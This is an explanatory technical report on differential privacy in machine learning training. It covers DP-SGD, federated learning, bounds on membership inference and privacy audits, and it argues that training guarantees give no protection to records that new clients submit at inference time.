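# Why differential privacy during training does not protect new clients at inference time

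## Differential privacy in training, and who counts as a new client

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for computing on personal data. A computation meets it if every possible result is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) dates the idea to a 2006 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, and names the 2020 United States census as its most notable government use. When the computation is the training of a machine learning model, DP limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one record in its training set.

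After training, people send the model new records, and most of these people were never in the training set. Suppose a group of hospitals trains a classifier with DP. The classifier reads a patient's record (age, symptoms, test results) and returns a probability for each of ten conditions. A company runs the classifier online. Later, a patient who has never visited any of the hospitals submits a record and gets ten probabilities back. This patient is a *new client*, the record is a *query*, and the company is the *provider*.

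The hospitals' patients have a guarantee with a formula behind it. What the new client has depends on the exact terms of that formula.

### The definition

DP is a property of a procedure, which has to involve randomness. Fioretto and colleagues show why with a firm of 25 people that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires Rick, and then announces a new average of $505,000. Each average looks harmless alone, but together they let anyone work out that Rick earns 26 × 505,000 − 25 × 500,000 = $630,000. If the firm had added random noise to both averages, it would have been unclear whether Rick's salary or the noise had caused the change.

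A randomised procedure *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of adjacent data sets *D* and *D′* and every set *S* of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

In the hospital example, *M* is the entire training run, *D* is the hospitals' pooled records, and the output is the numbers (weights) that make up the classifier. The probabilities come only from the random choices inside *M*. The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D′* swapped, so neither data set can make any outcome much more likely than the other does.

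The *adjacency* rule determines which data sets count as neighbours. Under add/remove adjacency, *D′* is *D* with one record added or removed. Under exchange adjacency, the two have the same size and differ in one record, which is equivalent to a removal followed by an addition. An ε means little unless the reader knows which rule it assumes and what counts as "one record".

The parameter ε caps the ratio between the two probabilities at e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 7.4 at ε = 2. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) gives the usual interpretation, which treats ε = 1 as strong privacy and ε = 10 as reasonable. But at ε = 10 the cap is about 22,000, so the worst-case guarantee is very loose, and any reassurance has to come from real attackers learning less than the worst case allows.

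The parameter δ is a margin of error, and it must be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. A procedure that published each patient's full record with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With a million patients and δ = 10⁻⁶, it would expose one patient on average.

Two rules make the definition usable. The first is *composition*. If one procedure has privacy loss ε₁ and a second, run on the same data with fresh randomness, has privacy loss ε₂, then releasing both results has a privacy loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. This is because the probabilities of independent outcomes multiply, and so do the two ratios.

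Under the *post-processing* property, no calculation on a DP output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the protected data again. If *g* is such a calculation, *g*(output) lands in *S* exactly when the output is one of the values that *g* sends to *S*, and the definition already covers that event. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies this to language models, stating that any inference after training is post-processing. The provider can therefore answer a million queries without using any more of the hospital patients' privacy budget. However, the inequality does not cover the record that arrives with each query.

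### Who sees the raw record

In *central DP*, a trusted party holds everyone's raw records and adds noise to what it releases. In *local DP*, each person adds noise to their own record before anyone else sees it. Local DP uses the same formula, but *D* and *D′* are any two values that one person's record could take.

The oldest local method, randomised response, predates the definition by four decades. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. The respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has the sensitive property says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone without it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so the method satisfies local DP with ε = ln 3, about 1.1. A single "yes" does not prove that the respondent has the property, but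 the surveyor can still estimate how many do, because the expected number of "yes" answers is a quarter of all respondents plus half of those with the property.

With 10,000 respondents, that estimate has a standard deviation of about 87 people. A trusted party that held the true answers could offer the same ε by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 to the count. This difference in accuracy is the main reason model training mostly uses central DP, as the hospitals in the example do. Somebody on the training side sees real records, and the noise protects patients from those who see the finished classifier.

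### How DP-SGD trains a model

Nearly all DP training uses a variant of differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training measures the model's error on a small batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction in which each weight should move to reduce that error), adjusts the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats. Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues (2017) note in *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* that it is generally hard to determine how much one record affects the final weights. But records affect the weights only through the gradients, so DP-SGD modifies the gradients.

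1. It draws a batch at random, so that any given record is usually absent from any given step.
2. It computes a separate gradient *gᵢ* for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient: if the length exceeds a limit *C*, it shrinks the gradient to length *C*.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise in proportion to *C*, divides by the batch size *B* and updates the weights θ.
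5. A running account, the privacy accountant, tracks the total loss over all steps.

In symbols, with step size η and noise multiplier σ:

$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert_2/C)},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big).$$

Clipping guarantees that adding or removing one patient changes the sum by at most *C*, however unusual that patient's record is. The noise then hides a change of that size. Without clipping, no fixed amount of noise would be enough.

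Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, trained a language model from Google's Gemma family this way for 100,000 steps, with an expected batch of about 518,000 text sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.61. After the division by *B*, the noise on each weight's gradient is roughly a millionth of the clipping limit, which is why DP training favours very large batches. The total privacy loss was ε ≤ 2. Adding up the losses from all 100,000 steps would have given a much larger bound, but modern privacy accountants use the exact shape of Gaussian noise and the fact that each record is left out of most steps.

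The guarantee described so far protects a single record. If a hospital stores five visits by the same patient as five records, the patient's protection is weaker. When δ = 0, the *group privacy* property gives a guarantee of *k*ε for a change of *k* records, so ε = 2 per record becomes ε = 10 for the patient. The remedy is a larger *privacy unit*. Kairouz (2024), in *Navigating Privacy Risks in (Large) Language Models*, lists the options for text, from the token (a word or piece of a word) through the training example, paragraph and document to the user and the organisation. At the same ε, a larger unit gives much stronger protection. One way to achieve user-level DP, according to Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, is to cap the number of examples each user contributes and then run DP-SGD with more noise.

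### When the unit is a whole hospital

Hospitals often cannot pool their records. In *federated learning*, each hospital keeps its own records, trains a copy of the model on them, and sends only the change in the weights to a central server, which averages the changes. Researchers call the participating hospitals "clients", but in this report a "new client" is a patient who arrives after the model has been trained.

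Keeping the records at home is no privacy guarantee by itself. Fioretto and colleagues cite work in which the updates alone were enough to reconstruct the original data with high accuracy. Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, therefore applied the DP-SGD recipe one level up. In each round the server picks a random subset of clients, scales down any update above a length limit, adds Gaussian noise to the sum and averages. When the accountant's δ reaches a preset threshold, training stops. The finished model then hides whether a given client took part at all. (The server still sees each update before adding the noise, so this is central DP with a trusted server. The authors also set the length limit from the median of the raw updates without adding noise to it, and admit that this is strictly speaking a violation.)

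They tested the method on images of handwritten digits, at ε = 8. Without DP, 100 clients reached 97% accuracy.

| Clients | Threshold for δ | Rounds before the budget ran out | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻³ | 11 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 54 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 412 | 96% |

Hiding one participant among a hundred takes a lot of noise relative to the signal. Geyer and colleagues suggest that several hundred hospitals might accept the loss in accuracy, because none could do as well alone. Classifying digits is much easier than diagnosing patients, though, so the table is better evidence for the trend than for a medical classifier's accuracy.

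Client-level DP also protects individual patients from anyone who sees only the released model. Changing one patient's record changes one hospital's data, and the guarantee hides the entire hospital. At worst, ε doubles and δ rises, because changing a record is equivalent to removing the hospital and adding it back with that record altered. The protection is weaker for a patient with records at several hospitals, because the guarantee covers one hospital at a time. *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026), which used client-level DP on cardiovascular data, understates this protection. It notes that its privacy unit is the whole institution "rather than individual patient records", and says that patients rely mainly on the fact that raw data never leave the hospital.

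### Where DP training is in use

VaultGemma has one billion parameters and was, at its release in September 2025, the largest open-weight language model trained with DP throughout. Its stated guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence does not correspond to a person, because the data pipeline splits long documents and packs short ones together. The pipeline could also sample the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, the announcement that accompanied the report, that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it. They add that user-level DP would be better where the data map clearly onto users. By their comparison, the model is about as useful as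 a non-private one from roughly five years earlier.

Many developers avoid that drawback by applying DP only to fine-tuning, the shorter second stage in which a general model learns a particular task. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) finds that DP fine-tuning of language models approaches non-private quality on several tasks. The VaultGemma report objects that such a model is private only with respect to its fine-tuning data, while anything it memorised earlier remains at risk. If the hospitals had started from an ordinary pretrained model, the guarantee would cover their patients but not the people in the pretraining data.

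The best-documented deployment is Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones. Its small language models, which suggest the next word and correct typing errors, learn from what people type. In February 2024 Google Research reported user-level ε values between 0.994 and 13.69, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, for more than 30 of these models. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 every Gboard production language model that learns from user data had a DP guarantee.

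*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of the system, which collects encrypted training data from phones and trains inside protected server hardware, using code that outsiders can inspect. The unit of privacy is everything that one device contributes. In a live test with 3.5 million devices per arm, an English model cut the privacy loss to a third of the production model's without slowing typing. This comparison uses zero-concentrated DP (ρ), with values of 0.215 and 0.641. The usual conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), gives ε of about 4.7 and 8.3 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, so the improvement in ε is closer to a factor of two.

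These figures all describe training data. Someone who buys a phone tomorrow and starts typing is a new client of the Gboard model. Because the model runs on the phone, it can make suggestions without sending their words to Google.

### Inference time and its observers

The word "inference" has two unrelated meanings here. In machine learning, inference means applying a finished model to an input, and *inference time* is when this happens. In privacy research, an *inference attack* deduces a secret. Membership inference determines whether a known record was in the training set, and DP training bounds its success. Attribute inference uses a model and a person's known properties to deduce an unknown one. An attacker can attempt either attack at inference time, and the targets may be people who have never sent the model anything.

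Abadi and colleagues, several of whom helped to invent DP-SGD, said explicitly that they were protecting training data and not the inputs a model receives in use, for which they pointed to cryptography. They treated the two separately because a model can memorise its training data, while a system may not need to store a query at all, and because a person who benefits immediately from an answer may be happy to submit data they would never contribute for training. Kairouz includes among those whose privacy is at stake in a language model the user whose request reads "I am lactose intolerant, create me a pancake recipe". The model needs this medical fact to give a useful answer.

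Whether an observer could learn such a fact depends on the observer's *view*, which is everything the observer sees. Four observers matter for the patient with the ten-condition classifier.

| Observer | View |
|---|---|
| The provider | The submitted record, the answer, and usually the account or network address behind them |
| The recipient of the answer | The ten probabilities. The recipient may be the patient, or a doctor or insurer who receives the result |
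| Other users | The answers to their own queries, and later versions of the model if the provider trains on queries |
| Whoever later obtains the logs | Whatever the provider kept. This could be an intruder, a court or a company that buys the provider |

The people who design DP training have a different observer in mind. Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights, since such an attacker can also run any query. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* argues that many deployed language models expose only their outputs, so DP-SGD loses accuracy to protect against an attacker who does not exist in those deployments. Their disagreement is about how much an outsider can learn about the training records, whereas the provider learns the new client's record without any attack because the client sends it.

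Google's design document for On-Device Personalization, a system for training models on phone users' data, separates the two problems in the same way. For training, it draws a trust boundary around the user's device and a protected server environment, and requires everything that leaves the boundary to have a DP guarantee that holds even if the developer and all other users collude. For inference, the protection depends on whether the developer already has the input data. If they do, showing them the result raises no privacy concern, according to the document, because they could compute it anyway. If they don't, the document proposes running the model on the device and hiding the result from the developer.

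If a provider logs the patient's record, an intruder or a court may obtain it later. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that the two companies are in a dispute over "zero data retention" policies, which are promises not to keep customers' data, and that businesses increasingly want guaranteed control over their data. A provider that keeps such a promise leaves less to be found later, but it still receives the patient's record in order to answer.

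## How the training guarantee limits membership inference

Anyone who can query the hospitals' classifier can try to work out whether a particular patient's record was used to train it. If every patient in the training set had heart disease, learning that a patient's record was included reveals their diagnosis. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) describes the two best-known methods, which both rely on a model's tendency to make smaller errors on records it has trained on. The threshold attack by Yeom and colleagues measures the model's error on the record and classifies the record as a member if the error is below a cut-off. Shokri and colleagues train several imitations of the model on public data. Because they know which records went into each imitation, they can train another model to recognise members from the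 outputs.

DP training limits every attack of this kind, including those that nobody has invented yet.

### The bound

Suppose the hospitals flip a coin to decide whether to train on one patient's record *z*. On heads they train on their other records *D* plus *z*, and on tails they train on *D* alone. An attacker who knows *z*, and may even know every record in *D*, sees the finished classifier and must say how the coin landed.

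Two rates describe the attack. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it answers "member" when *z* was in the training set, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it answers "member" when *z* was not. Let *S* be the set of classifiers to which the attacker responds with "member". Then TPR = Pr[*M*(*D* ∪ {*z*}) ∈ *S*] and FPR = Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*]. These are the two sides of the DP definition, so

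$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta .$$

*DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026), a paper on attacking image generators, gives this short proof. The proof also covers an attacker who sees only the classifier's answers, because those answers are post-processing.

At ε = 1, an insurer who accepts a 1% risk of mistaking a non-participant for a participant (the false positive rate, FPR) can identify a participant with a probability (the true positive rate, TPR) of at most 2.7%. At ε = 8, the same formula gives about 30, which is above 1 and so does not limit the probability. The definition also applies to the answer "non-member", which gives a second inequality, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε(1 − TPR) + δ. At ε = 8 and the same FPR, this caps the TPR at 99.97%, so the guarantee still allows an almost perfect attack.

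Humphries and colleagues add the two inequalities together to limit the attacker's *advantage*, which is the TPR minus the FPR:

$$\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers when both worlds are equally likely. It equals (1 + advantage)/2, so when δ = 0 it is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest balanced accuracy |
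|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

*Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to derive the same upper limit on accuracy for an attacker who initially assigns membership a 50% probability. Most real attackers would start lower. With δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε, so an attacker who starts at 1% can reach 2.7% at ε = 1 and 97% at ε = 8.

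The guarantees Google has published for its Gboard keyboard models limit how accurately anyone can guess whether a given user took part in training. The limit is 73% for the model with ε = 0.994 and 99.9999% for the one with ε = 13.69.

### Why real attacks do worse

Attacks have reached the limit that DP sets on membership inference in experiments, but only when the attacker knew every training record except one. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, point out that real attackers rarely know this much and that real data sets are rarely the worst case for DP.

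A weaker attacker knows a pool of 2*n* people and knows that a random half of them are in the training set. This attacker's accuracy has the same ceiling, with ε replaced by a smaller number ε̃ that depends on the pool. In one simulation with normally distributed data, ε ≈ 28.5 became ε̃ ≈ 2.14, which still allows 89% accuracy. In another, with two extreme outliers in the pool, an algorithm with ε = 10 had an ε̃ of at most 0.123, which limits accuracy to about 53%. The outliers help an attacker who knows the other records far more than one who is unsure which of them are present. These simulations used a simpler DP algorithm than DP-SGD and training sets of six records, because computing time grows exponentially with the size of the set. They explain how a large ε can be safe in practice, but a hospital can't use them to determine how safe its own model is.

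The standard analysis of DP-SGD is also cautious because it assumes that the attacker sees the weights after every training step, whereas someone who attacks a finished model sees only the final weights. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024) report in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* that they tried and failed to prove a tighter bound for this weaker attacker, so for now the difference between the two attackers has been shown only in experiments.

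Do and Alabi tested membership inference on a model that generates faces. They trained it on 1,000 photographs, once without DP and once each at ε = 1, 4 and 10, and ran five attacks on each version. Without DP, the attacks identified between 10% and 22% of the members at a 1% false-positive rate. With DP, none identified more than 1.8%, although the DP bound would have allowed 55% at ε = 4 and nearly all of them at ε = 10. The attacks did no better at ε = 10 than at ε = 1, which suggests that all three settings reduced leakage below what a test of this size can detect.

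*Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) describes an experiment that follows the coin-flip test almost exactly. Each of 150 trials produced two image classifiers, one trained with a target picture and one without it. The attack correctly identified 104 of the 150 models trained with the target and 50 of the 150 trained without it, for a balanced accuracy of 51.3%. But the classifiers labelled only 37.8% of test images correctly, and an attacker can infer little about the training data from a model that learned little from it.

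The same problem is more acute in a genomics contest that the US standards agency NIST ran in 2025. Four participants each trained a model to predict the seed colour of soybeans from 125,767 gene variants, and some had fewer than a hundred records. Attackers had to say which participant, if any, had trained on each of 73 further records. In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, De Carvalho Bertoli (2026) combined seven attack models with the target model's error and got 53% right without DP, 38% at ε = 200 and 25% at ε = 10. Guessing gives about 26%. He then simulated ordinary federated training on the same task. The models reached about 93% accuracy without DP and 80–85% at ε = 200. At ε = 10, the setting that had reduced the attack to the level of guessing, the models had too few records to learn the task and never got above 47%.

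Even ε = 200, which provides no meaningful formal guarantee, disrupted some attacks completely. For the one participant whose membership list was available, a standard attack based on the model's error had found 12 of 13 members at a false-positive rate below 1%. At ε = 200 it found none, although de Carvalho Bertoli's combined attack still found four.

Fine-tuned language models trained with DP have resisted membership inference less well. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model in four ways on six data sets. They scored attacks by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Their strongest attack compared the target with a second model, fine-tuned in the same way on similar text. Without DP,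 its average AUC was close to 1. At ε = 8, it averaged 0.78 on text similar to the pretraining data and 0.73 on unfamiliar text. A weaker attack, which compared the target with the original pretrained model, scored 0.55 and 0.51.

The higher figures may be inflated. AUC has the same upper bound as balanced accuracy, e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so at ε = 0.1 no attack should average more than 0.525 when members and non-members come from the same source. But Marek and colleagues report 0.64 and 0.61. Unless the privacy accounting is wrong, some of that signal must come from something other than individual records, perhaps the comparison model or a difference between the two groups of texts. That part of the signal could also be present at ε = 8.

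### What an audit can prove

A failed attack proves little, because a better one may exist, but a successful attack puts a lower bound on ε. If the TPR is 30% at a 1% FPR, then ε must be at least ln 30, about 3.4, even if the developer claims a smaller value. *Privacy auditing* is this calculation with an allowance for sampling error. *SnapAudit* (2025) describes the procedure, in which the auditor takes a cautiously low estimate of the TPR, β, and a cautiously high estimate of the FPR, α, and computes ln((β − δ)/α).

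To get a strong signal, auditors plant *canaries*, unusual records whose presence is easy to detect. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, tested several kinds in a language model fine-tuned on Enron emails. They used DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of about 0.004, compared with 0.61 for VaultGemma. They measured leakage by μ, the distance between two standard bell curves that are as hard to tell apart as models trained with and without a given record. The formal guarantee was μ ≈ 13,000, or 572 under more realistic assumptions, and both values are too large to give any useful protection.

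The measured leakage was thousands of times smaller than the formal figure. Every older kind of canary gave a μ below 1.35, the level that Mitchell and colleagues treat as worrying. A μ of 1.35 corresponds to finding 75% of members with a 25% false positive rate, or to ε = ln 3. Only their own canaries, which a language model wrote with its randomness turned up, raised the estimate above 1.35. An auditor using the older canaries would have passed the model, so a low audit result can reflect weak canaries rather than low leakage.

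### When the attacker knows that the record is there

Some attackers already know that a patient took part and want to know whether the patient's test was positive. Against these attackers, the relevant rule is exchange adjacency, also called substitute, edit or replace-one adjacency. Most DP software instead reports ε for add/remove adjacency.

Because an exchange is a removal followed by an addition, the definition applies twice:

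$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\big(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta\big)+\delta = e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

A model with ε = 1 under add/remove adjacency therefore has ε = 2 at worst under exchange. Someone can be right at most 73% of the time when guessing whether the patient took part, and at most 88% of the time when guessing the test result of a known participant. In DP-SGD, ε can double because adding a record moves the sum of gradients by at most the clipping limit *C*, whereas replacing a record with one whose gradient points the opposite way can move it by 2*C*.

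*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters in practice. The researchers built pairs of records or gradients that pull the model in opposite directions. For each audit, they trained 2,500 models, half with one member of the pair and half with the other, and calculated an ε from how well they could tell the two groups of models apart. When they inserted the opposing gradients directly, the measured ε exceeded the add/remove figure and came close to the exchange figure. This held for an image classifier fine-tuned on 500 pictures, a text classifier fine-tuned on 5,000 sentences and a network trained from scratch on 50,000 shopping records.

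An attacker who could insert only a record, not a gradient, was less successful. Audits using inserted records still gave results above the add/remove figure in fine-tuning, especially when each record was used in many training steps, but not in the network trained from scratch. None of this breaks the DP guarantee. The ε reported by the developers of such a model would be correct, but it would not answer the patient's question.

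Cherubin and colleagues derive a bound for an attacker who knows all of a record except one sensitive attribute, and find that DP-SGD protects the attribute much better than it protects membership. This seems to contradict the result from Pradhan and colleagues, but that result is for the worst possible pair of records, while this bound depends on the actual data. Two versions of a patient's record that differ only in one test result will often produce similar gradients, which makes them hard for the attacker to tell apart. A hospital can rely on this only if it has checked its own data, because the general guarantee covers no more than the doubled ε.

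An attacker who wants to reconstruct a detailed secret faces a harder task. Suppose a record contains a four-digit code, and that all 10,000 codes are equally likely. For each code *i*, let *Sᵢ* be the set of models that lead the attacker to guess *i*. By the DP definition, the probability of landing in *Sᵢ* when the record contains code *i* is at most e^ε times the probability when the record is absent, plus δ. The sets don't overlap, so the probabilities for the absent record add up to at most one. Averaging over the codes gives

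$$\Pr[\text{correct guess}]\le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{10{,}000}+\delta .$$

At ε = 4, the membership bound allows 98% accuracy, but the attacker recovers the code with a probability of at most 0.55% (ignoring δ). At ε = 8 this limit rises to 30%, and a longer code would lower it. A guarantee too weak to hide that a patient took part can therefore still hide a random identifier in the patient's record. It protects a secret less if the attacker can mostly guess it beforehand or if it occurs in several records.

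Marek and colleagues also tested this kind of secret by planting canaries and checking how highly the fine-tuned model ranked them among alternatives absent from its training data. Their score, *exposure*, measures in bits how much the model narrows the search for a canary. At ε = 0.1, exposure was about 1.44, the average for a random ranking.

### When the records resemble one another

All of these bounds concern one record, with the rest of the training set held fixed. Humphries and colleagues studied what happens when members share something that non-members lack, which is realistic because a hospital usually trains on its own patients.

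The researchers used existing attacks that do not deliberately exploit resemblances among records. In the most extreme test, they sorted US census records into two clusters, trained on 10,000 people from one and took the non-members from the other. At ε = 1, the bound on the attacker's advantage is 0.46, but the attack's advantage was close to the maximum of 1. More natural splits had smaller effects. With heart disease data from Cleveland, Hungary, Switzerland and Long Beach, the attack did clearly better when all members came from one hospital than when the researchers shuffled the four sets together, although each set had only 123 to 303 patients. With Texas hospital records, the increase was modest when the members came from one health region.

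In another experiment, Humphries and colleagues attacked a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, which was easier to predict for the women in the data than for the men. When they trained the model only on women, the attack did about as well at ε = 0.01 as it did without DP on a balanced training set. When they trained it mostly on men, the attack could do worse than guessing, because it treated the women's small errors as a sign of membership. The attack was detecting which group a person belonged to, and this matched membership in the training set in the first case but not in the second.

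If all *n* records in a training set are copies of one another, only group privacy applies, with a loss of *n*ε. For *n* = 300 and ε = 1, the loss is 300, which is practically no guarantee. The estimates by Lowy and colleagues don't help here because they assume that the members are a random half of the pool.

Humphries and colleagues stress that this is not a flaw in DP, which guarantees only a limit on the effect of a single record. In the coin-flip test, if Cleveland trains its model without one particular patient, the attack will probably still call that patient a member, because the patient resembles the others. The true-positive and false-positive rates for this record are both high, and the difference between them is small, as DP requires.

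The coin-flip test is arguably a poor model of a real attack. A hospital trains its model once, and the attacker wants to know whose records were used. If a patient wants to hide that they were treated at the Cleveland hospital, it makes no difference to them whether the attacker inferred this from their own record or from other people's. Client-level differential privacy helps if Cleveland is one of several hundred hospitals. But if Cleveland is the only one, a guarantee strong enough to hide what its patients have in common would also prevent the model from learning it.

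### What taking part adds

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes add/remove adjacency as a model of the risk that a person runs by participating. For the hospitals' patients, this can be put in terms of consequences. Let *E* be any event that depends on the patient's record only through the released classifier, such as an insurer raising the patient's premium after studying it. Then

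$$\Pr[E \text{ if the patient takes part}]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[E \text{ if not}]+\delta .$$

If the premium had a 1% chance of rising anyway, taking part raises that chance to at most 1.1% at ε = 0.1 and 2.7% at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the formula guarantees almost nothing.

The 1% is the risk if the hospitals train the classifier without this patient and the insurer still studies it. DP limits only how much contributing a record can increase that risk, so a patient deciding whether to contribute can expect that refusing would make little difference to it.

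## Why the guarantee does not reach a record submitted later

A patient whom the hospitals ask for a record can compare a classifier trained with the record to one trained without it. A new client can't make this comparison, because the classifier is already trained and its weights stay the same whether or not the client uses it. The client must decide whether to send the provider a record, and the training guarantee has no term for that record.

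### The argument, premise by premise

Training is a randomised procedure *M* that turns the hospitals' pooled records *D* into weights, θ = *M*(*D*). Prediction is a function *f* that turns the weights and a query *x* into an answer, *f*(θ, *x*). The new client's record is *x*, which is not in *D*.

Suppose *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, and hold the query fixed. Computing *f*(θ, *x*) uses the weights and never goes back to the hospitals' records, so it is post-processing. For adjacent data sets *D* and *D′* and any set *S* of answers,

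$$\Pr[f(M(D),x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(M(D'),x)\in S]+\delta .$$

The same query *x* appears on both sides of the formula. The formula limits how much the answer to this query can depend on any one hospital patient, and therefore how much the client, or anyone else who sees the answer, can learn from it about that patient.

Protecting the client takes a formula in which the hospitals' data stay fixed and the query changes. Let *V*(*x*) be an observer's view when the client submits *x*. For every other record *x′* that the client might have submitted, and every set *S* of views, the client needs

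$$\Pr[V(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon_q}\,\Pr[V(x')\in S]+\delta_q .$$

This *query guarantee* is local DP applied to a query. In *Inference Privacy*, Tian and Tandon (2024) study a version that only has to hold for records within a chosen distance α of each other. It becomes local DP when α is infinite. They introduced it because DP had become the standard guarantee for training data, but there was no systematic framework for protecting queries.

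Changing the training set from *D* to *D′* never changes the query from *x* to *x′*, so the training guarantee does not include the query guarantee. The training guarantee might still imply the query guarantee indirectly, and ruling that out requires a counterexample.

### A classifier with ε = 0

Suppose *M* ignores *D* and always outputs the same weights, which a developer chose without using anyone's data. The output has the same distribution for every *D*, so *M* satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest possible training guarantee.

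A new client now sends the provider their genome in plain form. The provider's view is the pair *V*(*x*) = (*x*, *f*(θ, *x*)). Let *S* be the set of views whose first entry is this genome. Then Pr[*V*(*x*) ∈ *S*] = 1, and for any other genome *x′*, Pr[*V*(*x′*) ∈ *S*] = 0. The query guarantee would require

$$1\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon_q}\cdot 0+\delta_q ,$$

so δ_q has to be 1, however large ε_q is. A guarantee with δ_q = 1 permits everything, including publishing the genome.

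The proof uses no property of *M*, so it holds whether the model was trained with ε = 0.1, with ε = 8 or without DP. Lowering the training ε therefore gives new clients no extra protection. A query guarantee does not imply a training guarantee either. If a client randomises their record before sending it to a classifier that has memorised its training set, the client's query guarantee does nothing to protect the hospitals' patients.

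The training run draws its noise once, before the client arrives, so the noise does not randomize the answer to the client's query. A classifier with fixed weights normally gives one definite answer to each query. If *x* and *x′* get different answers, anyone who knows the weights can tell from the answer which of the two the client sent. Someone without the weights can submit both records and compare the results with the client's answer, because the noise in the weights is the same for every query.

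### What the new client has to hide

DP training makes it hard to tell whether a record was in the training set. The provider already knows that a new client's record was not, because it arrives after training has ended. Even a perfect defence against membership inference would not help the client, who needs to keep the contents of the record secret, such as age, symptoms and test results.

The guarantee covers the records used in training, not the people who supplied them. Suppose a patient whose record was in the training set submits a new one a year later. The guarantee still covers the old record, but the new one is as exposed as a record from someone who was never in the training set. If the new record repeats the patient's medical history, the provider also learns the facts that the training noise was meant to hide.

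Sending a query can itself be sensitive. Someone who consults a classifier for HIV risk reveals a worry about HIV before the provider reads any of their record. Even the query guarantee would not hide this, since it covers which record a client sends, not whether they send one. The client would need an anonymous connection to hide that.

### The scope that researchers and NIST give to DP

Abadi and colleagues wrote in their 2017 note that DP-SGD protects only training data. They observed that a common worry, "what can Big Brother infer about me?", concerns inference, and said it is outside the scope of the techniques they discuss.

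In the same note, Abadi and colleagues evaluate DP training against computer security design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in the 1970s. One of these, complete mediation, requires every access to sensitive data to go through the protection mechanism. They argue that the weights of a DP-trained model are not sensitive, so the principle need not apply to them, but that it still applies to raw training data in storage and in transit. A new client's query is also raw data in transit, and it does not pass through DP-SGD.

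In the draft of NIST Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Near and Darais (2023) warn that DP alone does not protect data while an organisation collects, stores and analyses them. Their section on machine learning covers models that memorise their training data and presents DP-SGD as the usual remedy. In the final version, NIST (2025) describes DP as quantifying the risk to individuals "when their information appears in a dataset". *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, likewise defines the guarantee by the inclusion or exclusion of a single data point.

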